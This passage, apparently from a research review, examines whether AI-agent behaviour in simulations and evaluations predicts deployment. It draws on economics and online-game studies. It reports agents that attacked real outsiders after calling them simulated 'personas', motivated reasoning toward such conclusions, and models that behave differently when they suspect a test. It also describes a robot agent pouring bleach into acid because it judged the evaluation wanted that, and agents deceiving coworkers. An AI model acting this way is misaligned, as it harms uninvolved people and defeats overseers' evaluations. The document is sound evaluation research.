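Simulation awareness can lead agents to cause more harm in a game world than they would in the real economy, because an agent that believes nobody can get hurt has less reason to hold back. Evaluation awareness can have the opposite effect, because an agent that suspects someone is checking its honesty may behave better than usual.

Suppose two models would each steal in 20% of real opportunities, 50% of those where they think the victim is simulated, and 5% of those where they suspect a test. Model A thinks the town is a game in 40% of its runs and real in the rest, so it steals in 32% of runs (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%). Model B suspects a test in 80% of its runs and thinks the town is real in the rest, so it steals in 8% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%). Model A looks four times as dishonest, although both would steal equally often in deployment.

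### Real people taken for characters

During cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, some models acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercises. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of an open-source software project after describing its targets as "personas". AISI published its investigation in November as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026).

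The researchers reconstructed the moment before the attack. In long tasks, the software replaces an agent's older history with a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" from that summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. They then either let a model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

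With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise, but it continued in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued.

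The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Runs counted as "continuing" also included those where the model prepared an attack without carrying it out. Asking a model about harm also draws its attention to harm, which the task itself may not do. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs where models attacked, depending on the model. So agents often attacked without considering whether their victim was real, rather than after wrongly concluding that it was simulated.

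When Mythos 5 did give reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, many were poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many real projects do. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. The model sometimes cited the year 2026 on the system clock as evidence of a simulation, although it was released in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged invalid, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its work, but they had no access to the training data that could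 confirm this.

### Whether to count misconduct in a known simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to complete an attack on an outsider, and how often its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to complete an attack | Called its tool results fabricated |
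|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Simulation awareness can't fully explain the attacks, because the model that made the most attacks seldom called its tool results fabricated. A low attack rate isn't necessarily a sign of caution either. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning.

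Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of a failure even when the agent says its world is simulated. Their main reason is that agents also say this when it is false. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's jobs is simulated, and the agent calls its world simulated in 90% of those jobs and in 0.76% of the real ones. Over 100,000 jobs, it will make this claim correctly 90 times and mistakenly about 759 times, so roughly nine in ten of its claims will be wrong, whereas all of them would be correct in a laboratory where every job is simulated.

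How sure an agent should be that its world isn't real also depends on the stakes. If an act would gain the agent 10 and make a real victim lose 1,000, the expected harm is smaller than the gain only if the agent is more than 99% sure that the victim doesn't exist. A careful agent with only a strong suspicion would hold back, so an agent that goes ahead on weak grounds shows poor judgement whether or not its guess is right.

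The objection is that an agent may have excellent grounds for believing its world is not real. GPT-6 Astra noticed real flaws in AISI's simulation, and an agent harms nobody if it correctly concludes that no real people are present. Counting its acts as attacks would penalise it for being observant, and the resulting rate would be weak evidence of how agents behave in deployment. AISI took this seriously enough to leave Astra out of the main analysis of the July incident.

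Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that simulation awareness may have caused some of the behaviour but doubt that it explains all of it. Within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target that it had called probably real. It also cited flaws that didn't exist, in one case calling a 64-character code suspicious because it had counted 63 characters. The stated belief may therefore be a justification for something the model would have done anyway. The instructions also excluded these targets, and breaking those instructions is a failure even if the targets are simulated.

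In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, Astra tried to complete an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it tried in 4 of 49. The world was as artificial as before, so the wording of the rule evidently mattered a great deal. The advice therefore seems right for claims that a model can break its instructions and about what makes that more likely. But it doesn't make 32% an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in deployment.

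### When a model looks safer because it suspects a test

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being evaluated that the results weren't reliable.

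Counting such mentions can miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. When the researchers asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified it as such a test in 45% of cases. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures, and perhaps outside them.

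*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured suspicion in a different setting, robot control. The benchmark has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. In one, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six versions, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The study covered six models and 11,480 runs, including harmless versions for comparison. The share of hazardous tasks that ended in the dangerous act rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase.

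Where Alt could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous runs that required a single answer and in 6% of those in which they acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If this pattern holds generally, simulations will underestimate how often robots do dangerous things. But the comparison doesn't show that suspicion made the model careful, because an obvious hazard might both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

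The effect is also too small to explain the main result, a rise in unsafe behaviour from 21% in single-answer runs to 43% in step-by-step runs. If suspicion lowered unsafe behaviour by 15 percentage points in every model, a drop in suspicion from 19% to 6% would raise the unsafe rate by about two points. Suspicion that the models didn't write down could add to this, and the GPT models returned too little reasoning to tell whether they were suspicious.

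Alt cautions that evaluation awareness doesn't appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to combine two bottles that turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. It reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

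A model's belief about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it suspects one. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made it suspect a test especially often, and ran each 500 times. The model complied in 57% of cases when its reasoning described a test of its abilities, compared with 25% when it described a test of its willingness to refuse. It refused least often when it mentioned no test at all. These correlations come from one model and one set of requests, but they fit the case of the robot that poured the acid.

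Agents may also misbehave in tests because they think researchers want to see it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, also became better at noticing signs of an evaluation. This makes it plausible that agents perform for researchers, but it does not show that they did so in any of the experiments above. An agent in a game world full of tools for theft and arson could easily conclude that researchers hope to see it use them.

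### An artificial place and a staged situation

Statements such as "this is a simulation" can express quite different beliefs. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work for four employees in a simulated company chat. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a certain colleague. They had to keep that private while another agent kept asking for a reason. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 made false claims or gave a true but misleading reason.

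Taraz and colleagues distinguish agents that see the environment as simulated from agents that see the situation as staged. An agent in the first group typically noticed that the clock moved forward only when it used a tool. An agent in the second group thought that someone had invented the people or the messages, or had set up the conflict to see what it would do. The distinction matters for harm because an agent's colleagues can be real even when its clock behaves strangely.

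Sorting agents into these groups took three rounds of automatic checking. Many statements that sound like simulation awareness are also true of a deployed assistant, such as that it wakes up when a message arrives or that a colleague's reply may come from another assistant. Counting words like "test" and "scenario" would give badly wrong results. Some models showed substantial awareness, but Taraz and colleagues found that it didn't suppress deception. This is evidence against the prediction that agents behave better when they suspect a simulation, at least in an office scenario where the agent misleads people to protect its user.

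Removing obvious clues can make agents less likely to write that their world is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat and its crew. At first the agents inferred that the habitat was simulated, because the sensor clock started at zero and the crew had placeholder names. The researchers then used realistic dates and replaced the names. In the 672 runs they analysed after these changes, only three of the agents' reports contained words such as "simulation", and the agents didn't claim to be in one in any of the three. The researchers note that the changes affected what the agents wrote, but don't guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

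Telling an agent that its work is real may have less effect than expected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a special marker when its situation looks like an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can also evaluate a deployed model.

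### What follows for an openly artificial world

An agent in Minecraft can tell that its world is made of blocks, so more realistic dates and names wouldn't convince it that the world is real. It is also unremarkable when the agent writes "this is a game." Researchers need to know whether it also thinks that the other villagers are characters whose losses don't matter, or that it should make the village interesting to watch. Counts of thefts and votes can't reveal this, so researchers have to read the agent's reasoning, where the model supplies it, or ask the agent.

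AISI's advice is also harder to apply in game worlds. An agent in a security exercise that attacks an outsider has broken its instructions even if the outsider is simulated. In Minecraft, emptying another player's chest may be a legal move. It is misconduct only if the agent has a rule against it, as agents in Emergence World did, and breaking a rule in a game is weaker evidence that the agent would harm a person. The threshold of 99% certainty doesn't establish misconduct either, because an agent that knows it is playing Minecraft against other programs has good reason to be certain.

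How agents behave in an openly artificial world is still relevant to deployment, because agents sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Suppose an agent makes this mistake in 0.76% of its real jobs, and attacks someone in 30% of those jobs and 0.01% of the rest. In a million jobs, it would carry out 2,280 attacks in the jobs it misjudged and about 99 in the others, so 96% of the attacks would come from misjudged jobs. A game world would be a reasonable guide to how such an agent behaves in those jobs, but not in the rest of its work. The 30% is invented, and no study has measured what deployed agents do in jobs they take for simulations.

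Researchers could easily test how much a game-world result depends on these beliefs by running several pairs of Minecraft villages. In one village of each pair, some chests would belong to human players who log in every evening, and the prompt would tell the agents this. People do play Minecraft together online, so the claim is plausible. If theft from those chests were much rarer than from the same chests in the other villages, the original count would mostly have measured how agents play. If it were about the same, either the agents don't care who owns a chest or they don't believe the prompt, and researchers would have to read the agents' reasoning to try to tell which.

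## What human players and laboratory games show about transfer

Participants in experiments also know someone is watching them, and economists have argued for two decades about how much this distorts the results. In some studies, the same people faced comparable choices inside and outside the laboratory, so researchers could measure how much their behavior differed. Online games provide a second source of evidence, because their players spend months in worlds whose rules a company wrote.

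### Generosity in front of an experimenter

Experimental economists measure generosity with simple games played for real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, but more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the sum. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that results like this probably exaggerate how generous people are in many markets.

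Their argument starts from a model in which the value of an action a to a person has two parts:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which grows with the stakes v. M is the moral cost or benefit, which depends on the harm to others (and so on v), the strength n of the social norm against the action, and the scrutiny s. In a made-up example, a dealer can earn an extra $10 by passing off a damaged baseball card as perfect. If cheating feels as bad as losing $4 at his stall, where nobody would know, and $12 in front of a researcher, he will cheat at the stall but not in the laboratory.

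List found something similar among real card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not oblige them to. He then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers they were in an experiment. There, paying more hardly improved the card unless the buyer could have its quality checked and might come back, conditions under which honesty protected the dealer's reputation.

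Other evidence is more mixed. In one study, 46% of dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, compared with 16% when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, but two other studies cast doubt on this result. Raising the sum to be divided from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, while raising it to $40 made no visible difference. Dealers who declined to take part in the laboratory were less generous at the show than those who agreed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

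Experimenters also decide what participants can do. Dictators gave little when they could also take up to $10 from the other player. How much they gave therefore depended on the options researchers included, much as the crimes in Emergence World depended on its tools for theft and arson.

Experimenters don't control the norms that participants bring with them. Researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and got very different results. The Orma recognised one game as a *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for a road or a school, and gave generously. Similarly, a language model that gives the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma is drawing on examples of the game from its training.

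Finally, most laboratory sessions last about an hour. In one experiment at a real workplace, employees who received a gift from their employer worked harder for the first few hours but no harder over the following days. This supports Akkil and colleagues' case for long runs, since a short test would have caught only the temporary effect.

### Direction and size

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises a reply in which the economist Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments. He held that these factors matter less than Levitt and List suggest and that experimenters can change most of them when necessary. He also saw no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a particular market fail to generalise to it. In his view, a study meant to guide policy has to predict behaviour in its target setting, but generalisability is irrelevant to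 a study of general principles.

Kessler and Vesterlund reject this last point, because a general principle ought to hold in other places with similar characteristics. But they require only that the direction of an effect carries over. Using a framework by Falk and Heckman, they write an outcome as

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N),

where X₁ is what the experimenter varies and the rest is everything else that affects the outcome. For the size of an effect to carry over, the effect of X₁ must not depend on the other factors, and it must be proportional to the change in X₁. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that Y always rises (or always falls) with X₁ and that no difference in the other factors reverses this. Levitt and List largely agree, and have written elsewhere that the direction of laboratory findings probably generalises even where the size doesn't.

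Simulated societies can fail even the weaker condition. In the lake experiments, imitation slightly lengthened a group's survival when the agents couldn't vote on rules but shortened it when they could. A researcher who had studied only groups without voting would have given the wrong advice about imitation to a society that voted.

Neither side wanted to abandon the laboratory. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that economists can't draw strong conclusions about generalising until more field experiments connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, adds that without experiments economists would have only naturally occurring data, which makes causes hard to identify.

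### Whether generous players are generous people

Somebody choosing a model for a shop wants to know which one is more trustworthy, and an average effect doesn't show this. The equivalent question about people is whether those who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested this with 363 volunteers in London, who came to a laboratory on three days of the same week.

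On the first day, the volunteers rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for money, including the dictator game. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. As they left, a research assistant made one of five requests to each of them.

| Request | People asked | Share who agreed or gave |
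|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Donate to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Donate to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Donate to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Of the 48 correlations Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated between decisions in the games and responses to the requests, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The games also predicted the volunteers' reports of past good deeds poorly. But volunteers were fairly consistent from one game to another, since two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant. The games apparently measured something stable about people that had little to do with how they responded to the requests.

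The study could easily have missed a weak connection. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.14 would go undetected about five times out of six. A correlation that weak is realistic. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, the version published in *Management Science*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier research, in which 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were significant and the average was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 explains about 2% of the differences between people (0.14²), and even this may be too high, because studies that find a connection are easier to publish.

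### Prices and a plague in online games

Online games last much longer than laboratory sessions and have far more participants. Castronova, Williams and colleagues (2009) studied transaction records from EverQuest II, a fantasy game whose players make, buy and sell goods, in *As Real as Real?*. They calculated production, consumption, prices and the money supply using the definitions economists apply to countries. These figures changed over time in ways consistent with standard economic theory.

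While the study was under way, the company opened a new copy of the game with the same rules. The new copy's economy started from nothing, but its economic totals soon almost matched those of the existing copies. Castronova and colleagues took this as a sign that a virtual world's design largely explains its economy. That makes results repeatable within the game but weakens the case for transfer, because a real economy has different rules.

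In Emergence World, by contrast, towns with the same rules ended very differently when their residents ran on different models. One likely reason is that individual peculiarities average out among thousands of players but not in a town of ten copies of one model, which share the same peculiarities.

In September 2005 Blizzard, the maker of World of Warcraft, added a dungeon whose final monster infected players with "Corrupted Blood", a spell that drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. The infection was supposed to stay in the dungeon, but players' pets carried it into the cities. Computer-controlled characters passed it on without dying, while weaker players died in large numbers. Quarantines failed, and Blizzard had to change the game to end the outbreak.

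Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) argued in *The Untapped Potential of Virtual Game Worlds to Shed Light on Real World Epidemics* that epidemiologists could learn from a disease outbreak in an online game. Epidemic models need assumptions about how people react, and researchers can't release a disease to test them. In the game, some players with healing powers went to help the sick, other players fled, and some spread the infection on purpose.

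The obvious objection is that death in the game had little consequence, since a dead character returns within minutes. Lofgren and Fefferman acknowledged this, but pointed out that players put a lot of time and feeling into their characters. Their reply is reasonable as a defence of the claim that such reactions occur, which modellers can then allow for, but much less convincing as a defence of using the game to estimate how common they are. Far fewer people would spread a disease for fun if it could kill them for good, so a model that copied the proportion of deliberate spreaders from the game would be badly wrong.

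### The mapping principle, and where agents differ

In *The Mapping Principle, and a Research Framework for Virtual Worlds* (2010), Dmitri Williams, a communication researcher who had worked on the EverQuest II study, uses "mapping" for the extent to which people behave in a virtual space as they do in the corresponding real one. He argues that researchers should test for mapping instead of assuming it, and should consider group size, player characteristics, the context and what the software allows. One world can therefore map well for some behaviours and badly for others. Trade in EverQuest II probably maps better than risk-taking in World of Warcraft, because players of both games have limited time to earn money, as people do in real life, but their characters do not die permanently.

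Even in trade, agents are less comparable to people in the real economy than human players are. A player may spend 50 hours of their life earning a sword, may be able to sell it for real money, and can lose friends by stealing one. An agent that loses a sword loses only a database entry. It values the sword because of its prompt and its training data, which include fiction, game guides and economics textbooks. Simulated bakers who haggle may be imitating written accounts of haggling, and may not respond to scarcity as people would.

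Researchers could test this by changing the consequences of a loss without changing how the prompt describes it. People who bear the loss would eventually adapt, but agents may not, judging by how they repeat irreversible actions without taking extra care.

Agents are easier to test repeatedly than people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could make only one request of each volunteer, because a second would have aroused suspicion. With agents, a researcher can start a fresh copy for every request, with no memory of the others. Repeated tests help to measure each model precisely, but they don't provide more models to compare. The London study had hundreds of different people, while 300 copies of one model provide little evidence about whether games can rank models. With 20 different models, the correlation between their conduct in games and in deployment would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically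 significant.

### Limits on claims

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose rules for what researchers may conclude from simulated societies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. They are mainly concerned that agents are too alike. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely next words, which favours common responses over rare ones and produces what they call an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers (33, 50 and 66) but gave other answers much less often than people do.

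Granovetter's model of riots, which Wu and colleagues cite, shows why differences between people matter. In an example with 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person starts, the next follows, and eventually everybody riots. If the person whose threshold is 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01. If everyone had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start. A simulation that represents the average person accurately can therefore still be wrong about the outcome.

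Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers

- check a simulation more thoroughly when the research question depends on differences between individuals,
- report the spread of behaviour as well as the average, and
- claim only broad patterns at group level when the spread is too small.

The review applied these standards to 21 studies. Fourteen compared their agents with human data or published findings. All 14 checked the averages, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less variety among agents than among people. Nine studies asked questions that depend heavily on individual differences, and four of these checked both the averages and the spread. Eighteen of the 21 studies limited their claims to broad group patterns.

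Even the broad patterns can conflict. One study found that older models kept cooperating when partners cheated up to 30% of the time, while another found that a model never resumed cooperating after a single betrayal. The games, prompts and models differed, so Wu and colleagues want researchers to look for results that contradict their own and use them to work out where a finding stops applying.

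To apply to deployed agents, these rules need to use the agents already working in a market as the comparison, and those agents may be more or less alike than people are. Identical agents may be realistic for a single firm, but an open market has models from several developers working under different instructions. A town that runs on one model might therefore not produce a chain reaction like Granovetter's riot.

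### Safety factors

A business deciding whether to launch its agents needs an estimate of how often they will fail, as well as a list of caveats. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a safety factor, as engineers do. If a failure occurs at rate p in a simulation, the business plans for a rate of p × n in deployment. The factor n is small for a well-tested simulation of a narrow task and large for a model of something complex.

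Reid and colleagues give no formula for n, but they list simplifications that should make a business less confident. Testers may examine agents one at a time, give them fewer tools than they will have at work, use toy scenarios, stop after a short time or feed them unusually tidy information. A business can also compare the simulated and actual rates in its own records of earlier systems.

Suppose a wholesaler wants agents to process orders. In 2,000 simulated orders, they send the wrong goods ten times, a rate of 0.5%. Of two earlier systems, one made mistakes twice as often at work as in simulation, and the other four times as often. The new agents will also have to read customers' emails, which the simulation replaced with tidy forms, so the wholesaler multiplies the simulated rate by six (n = 6) and plans for 3%. With 5,000 orders a month, that means 150 mistakes, but the staff can correct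 only 60. The agents would have to get the simulated rate down to 0.2% before launch (0.2% × 6 × 5,000 = 60).

Reid and colleagues recommend increasing exposure in stages, from simple simulations to an isolated test environment, then a limited pilot and finally full deployment under monitoring. If the improved agents have a 0.2% error rate in simulation and then make seven mistakes in a pilot of 1,000 orders, their error rate in the pilot is 3.5 times the simulated rate. But with so few mistakes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.3% and 1.4%, or up to seven times the simulated rate, so the wholesaler has no good reason to lower the factor yet. Close supervision during a pilot can also hide problems, so the count should include mistakes that employees catch in time.

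The method doesn't work when a simulation shows no failures, since zero multiplied by any factor is zero. After 2,000 orders without a mistake, the wholesaler can only be 95% confident that the simulated rate is below about 0.15%, and should multiply that figure instead. No factor can correct for a failure that the simulation makes impossible. If no simulated customer ever forges an order, the simulation can't show how often the agents would fall for a forgery.

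One correction factor per system is also not enough. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT were fairly close for most kinds of misbehaviour but far too low for calculator hacking, so a factor of 6 would have been larger than needed in most cases and much too small for calculator hacking. A shared factor also can't correct a ranking, because multiplying two agents' failure rates by the same number keeps them in the same order, even if that order would reverse with real customers.

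Reid and colleagues limit their advice to agents that a single organisation controls. When agents deal with strangers' agents, the strangers can change their models and tactics at any time, so a ratio the wholesaler measured last year may no longer apply.
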